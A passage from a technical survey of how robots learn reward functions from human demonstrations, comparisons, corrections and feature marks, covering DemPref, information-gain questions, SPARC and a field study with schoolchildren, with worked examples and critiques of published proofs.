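Ghosal and colleagues advise setting β too low rather than too high. They argue that this is safe even when people never make mistakes, because the true reward function then remains among the best-fitting ones at any β. But their proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim fails when the denominator is included. A candidate with twice the true penalty for the laptop gives a rejection a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.88, so it fits a flawless owner's rejections better than the true candidate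 does. Their simulations on small grids support the advice better, since overstating β did much more damage than understating it.

A robot can also estimate β. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people four known reward functions to aim for, collected five inputs for each, and fitted β to how well the people did. The fitted value helped even when the people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, although the Boltzmann model describes neither bias. It didn't help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen.

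Seven real people then took part in a study with deliberately slippery controls for demonstrations. The fitted β gave better results than the usual default of 1 for demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Calibration is difficult because the owner has to pretend to want something else for ten minutes. This is possible in a laboratory, but Ghosal and colleagues admit that they chose the procedure for simplicity, not for practical use.

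### Demonstrations as a prior, comparisons as a refinement

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built a complete teaching procedure on this kind of belief. They called it DemPref, and Bıyık and colleagues later extended it. In the later version, DemPref works as follows:

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations, and the robot turns them into a belief about the reward weights.
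2. The robot searches for the comparison that it expects to learn most from, after subtracting the cost of asking.
3. If even the best comparison costs more than it is worth, the robot stops.
4. Otherwise the robot shows the runs, updates its belief with the person's choice and returns to step 2.

The belief after step 1 is

belief(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · Φ)

where Φ holds the feature totals of all the demonstrations added together. This formula is simpler than the full Boltzmann model because it omits the sum over all the other runs that the person could have produced. It favours any weights that give the demonstrations a high score, even if other runs would score higher still. With time as a feature, for example, a five-second demonstration would make a reward for dawdling more probable than a penalty. Bıyık and colleagues set this β at 0.02 in most of their experiments, which limits how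 far one demonstration can move the belief.

### Picking a question that is worth answering

Most possible comparisons waste the person's time. In *Iterative Cost Learning from Different Types of Human Feedback*, Arenz and Neumann combined two simulated demonstrations with comparisons between random runs on a small grid, treating each answer as a hard limit on the reward weights. Only about 60 of the 10,000 answers affected the result, because the rest followed from what the robot had already learned.

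Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain, the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward:

information gain = H(answer) − average over R of H(answer | R)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has zero. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. H(answer | R) is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward function, so it measures how hard the person finds the choice.

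Before the owner has rejected anything, the robot could ask them to choose between the straight path and the detour. With β = 2, H(answer) is 0.98 bits and the average of H(answer | R) is 0.68 bits, so the question is expected to give 0.30 bits of information about R. If the robot instead showed two identical runs, the owner would pick one at random whatever R is. H(answer) and the average of H(answer | R) would both be 1 bit, so the gain would be zero.

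The 2019 version of DemPref used an older rule called volume removal, which gives higher scores to questions whose possible answers the robot predicts are about equally likely. It scores the identical runs at 0.50 and the useful question at 0.49. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same run twice is always among the rule's top-scoring questions. In practice, the rule often produced pairs that people could hardly tell apart.

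They compared the two rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier to answer on all three tasks. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

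Letting people answer "about equal" also helps. The model of their answers includes a parameter δ, which sets how large a difference must be before people notice it. With δ = 1, people comparing two equally good runs answer "about equal" 46 per cent of the time, whereas a forced choice would make them pick one at random. The extra option reduced wrong answers in simulation, and in three of four tasks the robot learned faster, partly because "about equal" answers are informative.

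Bıyık and colleagues cite later research in which questions chosen by information gain were easy to answer but could mislead people into thinking the robot had not understood things it had already learned.

### What one demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues tested how much the demonstration helped on a driving simulator, a simulated lunar lander and a simulated robot arm. They measured how closely the direction of the weights in the robot's belief matched that of the true weights. One demonstration followed by 10 questions did as well as 30 questions alone for driving, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm.

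More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one on the lander task, and on the driving task during the first 10 questions. On the arm task, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, even for the planning program that supplied them here, and three poor ones left the robot more confident in the wrong weights, so it needed extra questions to correct them. Setting β too high has the same effect.

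To get more out of a poor demonstration, Palan and colleagues also include it as a third option in the first question and ask the person to rank all three runs. The top-ranked run becomes the third option in the next question, so every question contains at least one sensible run. Ten such questions did as well as far more than 25 ordinary ones when the driving demonstration was low-quality, and as well as about 20 when it was high-quality.

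Palan and colleagues compared DemPref with Bayesian IRL in a study with real people. Fifteen participants each used both methods to train a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person gave five demonstrations for IRL, and one demonstration and 15 comparisons for DemPref. The researchers chose these amounts because they had taught a simulated robot about equally well. They then tested the learned rewards in a rearranged scene.

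People rated the DemPref robot better at the task than the IRL robot, and more of them would choose it for a similar job (p = 0.02 for both). The IRL robot often made no attempt to reach the goal. It had learned too large a penalty for approaching the block, and in one of the test scenes the block was closer to the arm than in training. As in the moved-laptop problem, an object had changed position, and learning a reward function did not prevent the failure because the learned weights were wrong.

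DemPref needed only one demonstration instead of five, but people did not rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). They spent more than 11 minutes in total waiting for the computer to prepare 15 questions, and one participant told the Stanford AI Lab that the IRL system took less of their time overall. With 15 participants, the study could have missed a real difference in ease of use. It also used the older volume-removal questions, so it provides little evidence of how easy the later version is to use.

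It leaves another gap, because nobody trained the real arm with comparisons alone. The evidence that the demonstration itself helps comes from simulated users.

### Do demonstrations have to come first?

Bıyık and colleagues state a theorem that a robot gains at least as much information by asking questions after the demonstrations as by asking them before. The idea is that the robot learns the same amount from a demonstration whenever it comes, but can ask better questions once it has seen one.

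The proof holds for a single question. The robot picks the best question for its current belief, so it cannot do worse than with a question picked for some other belief. But the proof fails when it applies the same inequality to a whole series of questions. DemPref chooses greedily, taking the question with the largest immediate gain, and a slightly better question now can lead to a much worse one next.

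A small counterexample has four equally likely owners. Two care about how the arm carries the cup, one of them about tilt and the other about speed. Two care about where the cup goes, one about the laptop and the other about the edge of the table. The robot can ask three questions:

- "Carrying or route?" Every owner answers correctly 90 per cent of the time.
- "Tilt or speed?" Owners who care about carrying always answer correctly, and the others answer at random.
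- "Laptop or edge?" Owners who care about the route always answer correctly, and the others answer at random.

Without a demonstration, "carrying or route?" is worth 0.53 bits and the others 0.50 each, so the robot asks that question first. The answer probably identifies the right pair of owners, and the robot can then ask the question that distinguishes between them, which is now worth 0.90 bits.

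Now suppose the robot starts with a very poor demonstration that points to the right pair only 55 per cent of the time. By itself the demonstration is worth less than 0.01 bits, but it changes the robot's first question. If it points to carrying, "tilt or speed?" is worth 0.55 bits, so the robot asks that first. The best remaining question is then "carrying or route?", worth 0.53 bits.

| | Questions first | Demonstration first |
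|---|---|---|
| First question | "Carrying or route?", 0.53 bits | "Tilt or speed?", 0.55 bits |
| Second question | The one that separates the likelier pair, 0.90 bits | "Carrying or route?", 0.53 bits |
| Total, with the demonstration | At least 1.43 bits | 1.08 bits |

So the theorem is false when the robot chooses a series of questions greedily. It holds when the robot plans the whole series in advance, because the robot can always ask the questions it would have asked without the demonstration. But finding the best series is NP-hard, which is why DemPref is greedy. Bıyık and colleagues note that choosing greedily by information gain comes with no guarantee.

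Asking for demonstrations first is still a sensible default, though the evidence for it is weak. In simulations of four tasks, with 100 random reward functions each, Bıyık and colleagues found that giving one demonstration before 15 questions consistently worked better than giving the same demonstration afterwards. The differences were small, and the demonstration was the best run that appeared in any of 500,000 ready-made questions, so the test favours demonstrations more than a test with joystick demonstrations would. An owner who can give both could reasonably choose the order by convenience.

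### When to stop asking

Questions yield less information as the robot learns. When its belief is split 50/50, asking the owner to choose between the straight path and the detour yields an expected 0.30 bits. This falls to 0.23 bits when the belief reaches 0.77, and to 0.11 at 0.91. If a question must yield at least 0.2 bits to justify the owner's time, the robot should ask twice and then stop.

DemPref follows this rule, stopping when no question is worth the effort of asking it. Bıyık and colleagues state that the rule is optimal, but their proof has a similar flaw. It assumes that no later question can be worth more than the best one available now. That holds on average for questions fixed in advance, but not for questions chosen based on earlier answers.

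The example of the four owners shows the problem. With a penalty of 0.6 bits per question, the best first question gains less than its penalty, so the robot stops at once. Two questions would have gained 1.43 bits against a total penalty of 1.2, so a robot that looked one step further ahead would have carried on.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule in simulation, using a cost function that favours questions in which the runs differ mainly in one feature, because people may find those easier to interpret. They set the overall level of the cost with 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others. The robot stopped close to the best moment in all four tasks. Real owners would be harder to satisfy, because there is no agreed way to weigh bits of information against minutes of their time.

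### Corrections in the same model

DemPref learns from a person's demonstrations and comparisons, and its reward is a weighted sum of features that someone has to supply. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* adds physical corrections and replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that needs no predefined features.

Mehta and Losey convert demonstrations and corrections into comparisons, which people can also give directly. For a demonstration, the computer makes slightly distorted copies of the path, and the network learns to score the original higher than the copies. For a correction, the network learns to score the corrected stretch higher than both the robot's original stretch and distorted copies of the correction. Training minimizes the sum of the errors on all three types of input, which serves the same purpose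 as multiplying the probabilities in Bayes' rule.

The system chooses a question by training three networks on the same data and looking for two runs that the networks confidently rank in different orders. It then plans the arm's movements directly for a high score instead of using reinforcement learning, whose trial and error would be slow or unsafe with a person standing beside the arm.

In a test with 15 simulated people, a simulated robot arm had two tasks: carrying a cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Every method received six inputs, and the robot behaved better after two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons than after six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. With this mix, it performed about as well as a Bayesian method that had the correct features from the start. In a separate user study, people preferred working with robots that learned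 this way to working with robots that used the imitation-learning methods included for comparison.

The distorted copies stand in for the huge set of runs the person could have produced, but they make the method rely heavily on the demonstrations being good. If the owner's hand drifts over the laptop, some of the copies will miss the laptop, and the network will learn to rate those copies as worse. The simulated people gave demonstrations that were good under their own reward functions, so the experiment didn't test this assumption much.

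Mehta and Losey let people choose which kind of input to give. By default, their system collects demonstrations, then corrections, then comparisons, and they justify that order with the DemPref theorem. The theorem does not support this order for a series of greedily chosen questions, but it may still be convenient, because people can't correct a robot that has not yet tried anything.

### Letting the robot choose the kind of feedback

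Once every input has a probability under every reward function, the robot can use information gain to choose between kinds of feedback as well as between individual questions. Jeon and colleagues tested this on simulated grids, where the robot could ask for a demonstration or a comparison at each step. Demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later. Using both led to better behaviour than demonstrations alone and required fewer inputs than comparisons alone.

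The simulated people in that test never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people are less reliable, comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations from the start, even if people are equally reliable at giving both. Someone who demonstrates almost at random has thousands of possible runs to choose from, and most of them reveal nothing about the reward. A comparison offers only two runs, and the robot can pick two that differ in a way that matters.

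This is a more serious objection to starting with demonstrations than the flaw in the theorem. The theorem assumes that the person will give both kinds of input and addresses only their order, but an owner with half an hour and a bad joystick has to decide whether to demonstrate at all.

A robot with the wrong β will also ask for the wrong feedback. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10). A robot that assumed a β of 1 for both had no basis for preferring comparisons, and using the correct β to choose questions was particularly important in this case. In their seven-person study, fitting β helped especially when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons.

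Choosing queries by information gain alone ignores the person's effort. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) also considers how much effort each feedback format takes and how likely the person is to respond. The robot already knows its task but has to learn which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. It can ask for approval, corrections, rankings or demonstrated actions, and it can ask the person to include how bad the side effect was when giving approval or corrections. It can also track the person's gaze.

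The robot first groups similar states and asks more questions in groups where its predictions have been wrong. It then picks the format f with the highest score:

score(f) = ψ(f) ÷ (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t ÷ n(f))

Here ψ is the probability of getting an answer and C is its cost. V measures how much the robot's model still differed from the person's feedback after it last learned from that format. The square root is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used, where t is the current round number and n is the number of times the robot has received feedback in that format.

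Anand and Saisubramanian call V the information gain, but DemPref maximizes a different quantity. Dividing by V favours formats whose answers the model can reproduce well, but a model may reproduce simple answers perfectly without learning much from them.

In four simulated tasks, the method caused about as many side effects as the alternatives, which included a version of Ghosal and colleagues' approach, or fewer. Avoiding side effects raised the average route cost in a navigation task to 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored them and 51 for one that knew about all of them in advance.

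The best order also depended on the task. Comparing the robot's actions with demonstrated ones worked better before corrections when the robot had to push a box, but after corrections when it had to avoid vases. This supports letting the robot adapt the order instead of fixing it in advance, but the test conditions were favorable. The robot was told from the start how much effort each format took and how likely people were to answer, and the method assumes that they answer immediately and accurately. Anand and Saisubramanian have not yet tested the method with real users.

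## Letting the supervisor mark which parts of the state matter

An owner who stops a robot arm from carrying coffee over a laptop knows what was wrong with the movement, but the robot doesn't learn the reason from a "no". It has to infer the reason from further judgements, by comparing the situations in which the owner objected. This is quick when the state has two or three features and very slow when it has two hundred, most of them irrelevant to the decision.

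Senft and colleagues suggested that the supervisor should also give the reason, by marking the relevant parts of the state. Their proposal was for robots that interact with people, where examples are hard to collect. No simulator imitates people well enough for these robots to practise on, and people's reactions are noisy. Software can look for the relevant features without the supervisor's help, but one such method that Senft and colleagues cite needed about 1,000 samples per participant.

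### Judging an action before it happens

The marks extend a teaching method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), which Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2015) introduced in *SPARC*. With TAMER, the owner's judgement arrives after the arm has moved. With SPARC, the robot shows the supervisor what it is about to do and waits a moment. The supervisor can then do one of three things:

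- Let the action pass. The robot carries it out and stores a reward of +1 for it.
- Cancel the action. The robot doesn't carry it out and stores −1.
- Choose another action. The robot carries that one out and stores +1 for it.

At first the robot has no examples, so the supervisor chooses every action, in effect giving a demonstration. Once the robot has a few examples, it starts making proposals. The supervisor therefore gives demonstrations and rewards through the same screen, and nobody has to decide when to switch between them.

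Senft (2017) compared SPARC with interactive reinforcement learning in a study of 40 people using a simulated environment. Giving people control over the robot's actions substantially improved the teaching.

That control prevents mistakes only while the supervisor is watching. Because SPARC treats silence as approval, a supervisor who looks away from the screen for ten seconds approves whatever the arm does in that time, and the arm stores the approval for later use. This rule saves a lot of button presses, but a distracted supervisor can do more damage than with the 2009 version of TAMER, which learned nothing from silence.

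### Storing a judgement with its reason

A partial state keeps only the relevant dimensions of the full state and leaves the rest open. If the full state is (1, 0.2, 0, 0.5) and only the middle two numbers matter, the partial state is (–, 0.2, 0, –). The robot stores each judgement as an action, a partial state and a reward. If the supervisor later judges the same action in an identical partial state, the new judgement can replace the old one, so the supervisor can change their mind.

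To choose an action, the robot measures how similar the current state s is to each stored partial state s′:

Δ = 1 − (the sum of (s′ᵢ − sᵢ)² over the dimensions kept) ÷ n′

Here n′ is the number of dimensions kept. Every number in the state lies between 0 and 1, so Δ is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the worst possible one. Dividing by n′ puts long and short partial states on the same scale. The robot then does the following:

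1. For each action, find the stored judgement with the highest Δ.
2. Multiply that Δ by the stored reward, +1 or −1, to get the action's predicted reward.
3. Choose the action with the highest predicted reward.

This is a nearest-neighbour method with no weights to train, so a single judgement takes effect immediately. A new rejection also leaves earlier approvals of other situations unchanged, which avoids the problem in which one angry key press lowered the weight for moving towards the destination. However, the method has no equivalent of the rationality coefficient β, so a mistaken approval counts in full in every similar situation until a closer or identical judgement overrides it.

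A supervisor can mark what matters by correcting circles on a screen instead of picking numbers from a list. Senft and colleagues describe a game in which a robot helps a child learn which animals eat which. When the robot proposes moving the eagle to the rat, the supervisor's tablet shows the move with a circle around each animal. The two circles stand for the three numbers behind the robot's choice: the distance between the animals and the energy of each. The supervisor can correct the circles without changing the action, which tells the robot that the move is right but the reason is wrong. Ordinary approval gives the supervisor no way to do this.

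Circles are easy to draw but imprecise. A supervisor who circles two animals may mean only the distance between them, but the program will also store their energy. The supervisor may also rely on something the state leaves out, such as the child's bored expression, in which case no mark can express the reason.

### Two approved actions and one new situation

Suppose the arm's state consists of four numbers: the owner's position, how far the laptop is to the side of the cup, how far it is ahead of the cup, and the room's brightness. The owner has approved two actions so far, moving sideways (A) and moving straight ahead (B).

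| | Owner's position | Laptop to the side | Laptop ahead | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A, move sideways | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, move straight on | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The laptop is now exactly where it was when the owner approved moving sideways. If the arm compares all four numbers, the similarities are

A: 1 − (0.64 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.778

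B: 1 − (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.875

The arm proposes moving straight on, over the laptop, because the owner is standing in the same place as before and the light is the same. If the owner had marked the two laptop numbers each time, the arm would compare only those:

A: 1 − (0 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.0

B: 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.75

It would then propose moving sideways.

An owner who forgot to mark anything can still correct the error by cancelling the proposal and marking the laptop numbers. The arm stores −1 for moving straight on in the partial state (–, 0.2, 0.1, –). It then predicts −1 for that action whenever the laptop is in that position, regardless of the light or where the owner stands.

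Even with this repair, the predicted reward can change abruptly. Suppose the laptop numbers were also marked in the owner's earlier approval of moving straight on. The halfway point between the two judgements would then have the laptop at (0.45, 0.35), where both judgements have a similarity of 0.94. The predicted reward is about −0.94 on one side of that point and about +0.94 on the other, so a tiny movement of the laptop changes the prediction from near-certain disapproval to near-certain approval. More judgements near the boundary would improve its position but would not make the change gradual.

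### Too many dimensions, or too few

Irrelevant numbers do more harm as the state gets longer. In a state with 210 numbers, two relevant ones can lower the similarity by at most 2 ÷ 210, or less than 0.01. If the other 208 vary at random between 0 and 1, their chance differences typically shift the similarity by about 0.014, so the arm could pass straight over the laptop because the clutter elsewhere on the table happened to look right. The numbers in real states are not random, and many barely change from one moment to the next, but the two that matter still have very little influence.

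Marking too little causes the opposite error. Suppose the owner once approved putting the cup down and marked only where they were standing, giving the partial state (0.9, –, –, –). This matches the current state perfectly, so putting the cup down ties with moving sideways at 1.0. If the laptop shifts slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3 to the side, moving sideways drops to 0.995 while putting the cup down stays at 1.0. The arm then proposes putting the cup down next to the laptop, or even on top of it, because the owner is in the usual place.

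Dividing by n′ only partly corrects for this. If all the numbers are random, the average similarity is 0.83 for a partial state of any length, but short partial states are much more likely to match almost perfectly. A partial state with one number has a similarity of at least 0.99 about 19 per cent of the time. With two numbers this falls to 5.5 per cent, and with four to 0.6 per cent. The arm always looks for the best match, so it will propose an action too often if the owner marked it carelessly. It will also favour actions with many stored approvals, because they have more chances to match.

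The average of 0.83 is also a problem because even a completely unrelated approval yields a high predicted reward. Under the basic rule, the robot proposes something in every situation, however strange. The program that Senft and colleagues later used with children added a threshold, which it updated as judgements came in, so the robot could also propose nothing.

### A field study with 75 children

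In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019), Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested SPARC with partial states in two primary schools in Plymouth. Each child, aged 8 to 10, sat at a large touchscreen opposite a small humanoid robot. The screen showed ten animals that gradually lost energy, and the child kept them alive by dragging them to plants or other animals they could eat. A round ended when three animals had run out of energy. Each child played four rounds and took a test about the food web before the first, after the second and after the fourth.

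The robot's job was to help the child, and it had 655 possible actions, such as moving one animal closer to another as a hint, pointing something out, congratulating the child or repeating the rules. The state had 210 numbers, including the animals' energy, the distances between them and how recently various events had happened. The numbers for recent events let the robot learn about timing, even though the algorithm itself doesn't model time. Each one decayed after its event, so the state just after a child fed an animal was different from the state ten seconds later.

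The 75 children were split into three groups of 25. For the first group, the robot was passive after giving the initial instructions. For the second, a supervisor taught the robot through SPARC while it helped the children. For the third, the robot acted alone, using what it had learned from the second group's 25 sessions. The supervisor was a psychology PhD student who knew little about machine learning and was unaware of the study's hypotheses. She practised with two extra children, and the researchers then reset the robot's memory. In total, she taught the robot during a little over three hours of play.

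The results use Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. A factor above 3 counts as evidence for a difference, and one below 1/3 as evidence against it.

The autonomous robot reproduced the supervisor's timing well. Each type of action had its own typical delay after a feeding. For all five types that occurred often enough to analyse, the Bayes factor for a difference between the supervised and autonomous robots was between 0.13 and 0.21, which favours no difference. Like the supervisor, the autonomous robot never used the action that moved an animal all the way to another, and it almost never moved an animal away from something.

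The robot did not reproduce how often the supervisor took different actions. The numbers of congratulations, encouragements, rule reminders and hints per child differed clearly between the two groups, with Bayes factors from 22 to about 51,000. The result was inconclusive for drawing the child's attention to something. Senft and colleagues suggest that the nearest-neighbour method uses some stored examples far more often than others. The method's advantage for short partial states and frequently taught actions would produce this kind of bias, although the study did not test whether it was the cause.

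Matching the timing is also easier than it may sound, because the analysis groups all actions of one type together. It can show that the robot gave hints at about the right moment, but not that the hints were about the right animals. The researchers considered a complete comparison of the two policies impossible with 655 actions and 210 dimensions.

The children played better with an active robot. The researchers counted how many different correct feeding links each child discovered in a round, and timed how long the round lasted. These are the Bayes factors for the differences between groups:

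| | Supervised and passive | Autonomous and passive | Autonomous and supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different feeding links found | 512 | 246 | 0.15 |
| Length of the round | 118 | 2.90 | 0.29 |

The autonomous robot helped children find more links than the passive robot did, and about as many as the supervised robot did. The evidence for a difference in how long rounds lasted is weaker. The Bayes factor for the autonomous robot against the passive one is just under 3, and the factor for all three groups is 1.04, which is inconclusive. Many rounds ended at about 2.25 minutes, when unfed animals died, and this limited how much the groups could differ.

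The children learned something from playing, but not noticeably more when the robot helped, even though they played better. The learning gain, which is the share of the missing knowledge that a child picked up between the first test and the last, averaged 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one. The Bayes factor of 0.15 favours no difference.

A silent robot is also a weak baseline. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written policy, or even a random one, might have done as well as the learned policy. The children may have found more links because the robot kept moving animals towards their food, which a simple script could do.

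### Why the supervisor's work did not shrink

SPARC is meant to hand over the work to the robot gradually. As the robot's proposals improve, the supervisor should let more of them pass and choose fewer actions herself. In the field study, however, the numbers of accepted proposals, rejected proposals and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant from the first child to the twenty-fifth.

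In the published record of one minute with the 23rd child, the robot made eight proposals. The supervisor accepted two, told the robot to wait on four, and chose a hint instead of the other two. One of those four was a proposal to congratulate the child. A second and a half after telling the robot to wait, the supervisor selected a congratulation herself, by which time the child had fed another animal. The robot had proposed the right action slightly too early, but counting rejections treats that proposal as a failure.

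The supervisor herself felt the job became easier. In her diary, she described the first three sessions as a struggle in which she cancelled everything to avoid inappropriate suggestions. From about the twelfth session she let the robot do more, and eventually she typed notes on a laptop at the start of sessions while glancing at the tablet. But she never fully trusted the robot, and at the end she still tended to refuse its suggestions "even when they are valid". Senft and colleagues mostly blamed the pace of the proposals, which often left her no time to evaluate them.

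This affects the learning as well as her comfort. When a supervisor cancels a good suggestion because the next one is already on its way, the program stores −1 for an action she did not object to. A slower robot, or a separate button for "not now", would give it cleaner data. The study had only one supervisor, so another person might have formed a different habit.

### How much did the marks help?

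The field study can't settle this, because no group of children played with a robot that had learned from full states. The robot did learn a usable policy in a 210-dimensional space from 25 sessions, and the arithmetic suggests that comparing all 210 numbers would have worked badly. But a different learning method might have worked with the full state, and much of what the robot learned, such as congratulating a child soon after a feeding, may depend on only a few numbers that software could find without help.

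The timing analysis covers 1,216 actions from the supervised sessions, and the robot stored an example for each. When Senft and colleagues argued for marks, they had considered fewer samples than that, about 1,000 per participant, to be too many. The tasks are too different to compare directly, and this one had far more actions to choose between, but the total makes it harder to credit the marks with unusually fast learning.

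An easier experiment than another school study would be to replay recorded sessions to two copies of the program, one with the supervisor's marks and one without, and count how often each correctly predicts her next choice. A third copy, given the same number of randomly chosen features, would show whether her choice of features mattered or whether using fewer features was enough. The replays would not measure the effort of marking. Circling two animals takes a moment, but the supervisor had to do it while watching a child and rejecting proposals every few seconds.

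### From approval to a reward function

After training, the robot can predict whether the supervisor would approve of a single action. Like TAMER's predictions, these can't serve as a reward function for planning. SPARC stores +1 for every action it carries out, so a robot that added up predicted approval would fall into a praise loop.

Predicted approval is also limited by the supervisor's beliefs about what works. The supervisor in Plymouth approved of the robot's help, but it did not improve the children's test scores. A robot that acts on her predicted approval cannot detect this, while one rewarded for what children remember could in principle try something else.

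Senft and colleagues proposed such a robot as future work in their 2017 paper. The supervisor would give rewards during teaching, and the robot would combine them with the demonstrations to infer a reward function, as in IRL or TAMER. The partial states would help it generalize from few examples. The robot could then keep improving after the supervisor had left. They said the main obstacle is that, without a supervisor to think ahead, the robot has to deal with delayed rewards itself.

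Part of this is easy to add to existing methods. In the earlier TAMER example, two presses of the "bad" key lowered the weight for moving towards the destination from the demonstrated 0.3 to below zero. If the owner instead marks the laptop with each press and the update changes only the marked weight, the first press brings the laptop's weight to −0.26. Moving forward over the laptop then scores 0.04, still just above the 0 for moving sideways. The second press lowers the laptop's weight to −0.47 and the score for moving forward over it to −0.17, so the arm goes around. This takes one more key press than before, but the weight for moving towards the destination stays at 0.3.

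That robot would still look only one step ahead. To plan, it would have to interpret each judgement as evidence about the long-run result of an action. The Boltzmann model offers a way to do this. When the supervisor replaces the proposed action a with b, the probability under a candidate reward function R could be

P(b instead of a | R) = exp(βQ(s, b)) ÷ (exp(βQ(s, a)) + exp(βQ(s, b)))

Q is again the long-run value of an action, here under R. With β = 2, replacing "straight on" with "sideways" counts exactly as much as one of the earlier rejections of the straight path. The owner's approval then makes a penalty for the laptop more likely, without attaching a reward to the sideways movement that the arm could collect repeatedly. This approach would also use information that SPARC discarded in the field study, where it learned only from the supervisor's replacement and ignored the proposal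 she had turned down.

Interpreting silence requires more caution, because the owner may not have been watching. If the owner was watching and let the straight path pass, their silence favours "be quick" by about six to one under the same model. If there is an even chance that the owner wasn't looking, and so would have let anything pass, the ratio drops to about 1.5 to one. Using silence as evidence therefore means estimating how often the supervisor is watching, which probably changes as the supervisor gets tired or begins to trust the robot.

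A mark can carry more information than a judgement, which gives at most one bit. If four features are equally likely to be the reason for a rejection, a mark that reliably identifies the right one adds two bits. With 210 equally likely features, it adds 7.7 bits. The robot could use this information by treating a mark as evidence that the marked feature has a nonzero weight.

But the features that make an action right aren't always the ones that determine the reward. In the recorded minute with the 23rd child, the supervisor had the robot move the mouse next to some wheat. The child tried other animals first and fed the mouse about six seconds later. The mouse and the wheat are the relevant features for choosing that hint, but the benefit lies in the child's discovery, and perhaps in remembering it for the test. If the robot treated the marks as describing the reward, it would learn to value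 having mice near wheat and would push them together whether or not the child was paying attention. The supervisor would need two kinds of mark, one for what makes the action suitable now and one for what it is supposed to achieve.

The robot would also need to predict the consequences of its actions, because Q depends on them. This is manageable for the arm with the cup, which can calculate where its movements will take the cup and whether they cross the laptop. It is harder for a tutoring robot, which would have to predict how a nine-year-old will respond to a hint. Senft and colleagues turned to a human supervisor because they lacked accurate simulators of people. The combined method is therefore more promising for carrying coffee than for teaching, at least until robots can predict people's reactions well enough to plan.

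## Finding the relevant features by other means

Marking features requires a supervisor's attention during the task, when they have the least to spare. Researchers have also tried to identify the relevant features from recorded demonstrations, extra questions, separate lessons and ordinary language.

Suppose the arm has four examples that the owner labelled good or bad, and 20 irrelevant yes/no features, such as whether the lamp is on. If each feature is yes or no at random, it has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four labels. On average, 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25 features match by accident, and the chance that at least one does is 72 per cent. If the lamp feature matches, a reward function that penalizes lamplight fits the examples as well as one that penalizes passing over the laptop.

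Each new example halves the average number of accidental matches, so nine examples reduce it to 0.04. With 210 features, 13 examples reduce it to 0.03. If irrelevant features varied at random, a few more examples would solve the problem even for a state with very many features.

Real features often vary together. If the owner always works at the laptop in the evenings with the lamp on, the robot can't learn from a hundred more such evenings whether the lamp or the laptop matters to the owner. In tests in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), adding irrelevant features that varied with the relevant ones also led the trained policies into situations much farther from the training data, where a learned reward is least reliable.

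### Selecting features from demonstrations

Cobo, Zang and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic State Abstraction from Demonstration*, used software to look for the features that people's actions depend on. One version trains a decision tree to predict the person's action from the full state, then repeatedly removes the feature whose removal hurts the predictions least. It stops when the next removal would lower accuracy by more than 2 per cent of its current value, or bring the total loss above 10 per cent.

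Fourteen people each played the video game Frogger for ten minutes, steering a frog across a road full of cars. The state had 306 features, most of them describing parts of the screen that rarely matter. The software used all the games together to select between 9 and 12 features, including the five squares beside and just ahead of the frog. A reinforcement learner that used only these features won 97 per cent of its games. The people had won between 31 and 55 per cent, and a program that copied their actions won 44 per cent. A learner with all 306 features was winning less than 0.2 per cent of its games after almost 1.7 million steps.

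Each sample is a single step of play, and participants produced about 1,000 each in ten minutes, which Senft and colleagues considered too many. The best player's 1,252 samples were enough for an 88 per cent success rate, even though the software missed one of the five key squares. In the Plymouth schools, the supervisor took more than three hours to produce a similar number of samples.

The game already supplied rewards for crossing the road and penalties for dying, so the method does not learn a reward function. It treats two situations as the same state if they call for the same action, even when one is much closer to the goal. Learning algorithms that estimate a state's value from the value of the next state can fail when situations are grouped this way, so Cobo and colleagues averaged the results of complete games instead.

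For reward learning, the bigger weakness is that the software can only find features that influenced the demonstrations. When the laptop was at the edge of the table, the owner's movements did not depend on it, so the software would discard the laptop. It would keep the lamp if the lamp happened to predict the owner's movements.

### Asking which feature mattered

A person can usually say why they preferred one run to another. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a second question, which asks for the feature most responsible for the choice. They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributed most to the difference in reward:

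P(feature f) = exp(β × |w_f × d_f|) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all features

Here w_f is the feature's weight, and d_f is how much the two runs differ in that feature. (One version of their formula omits the absolute value around the weight, which would make a strongly disliked feature the least likely answer. The version they fitted to people's answers includes it.)

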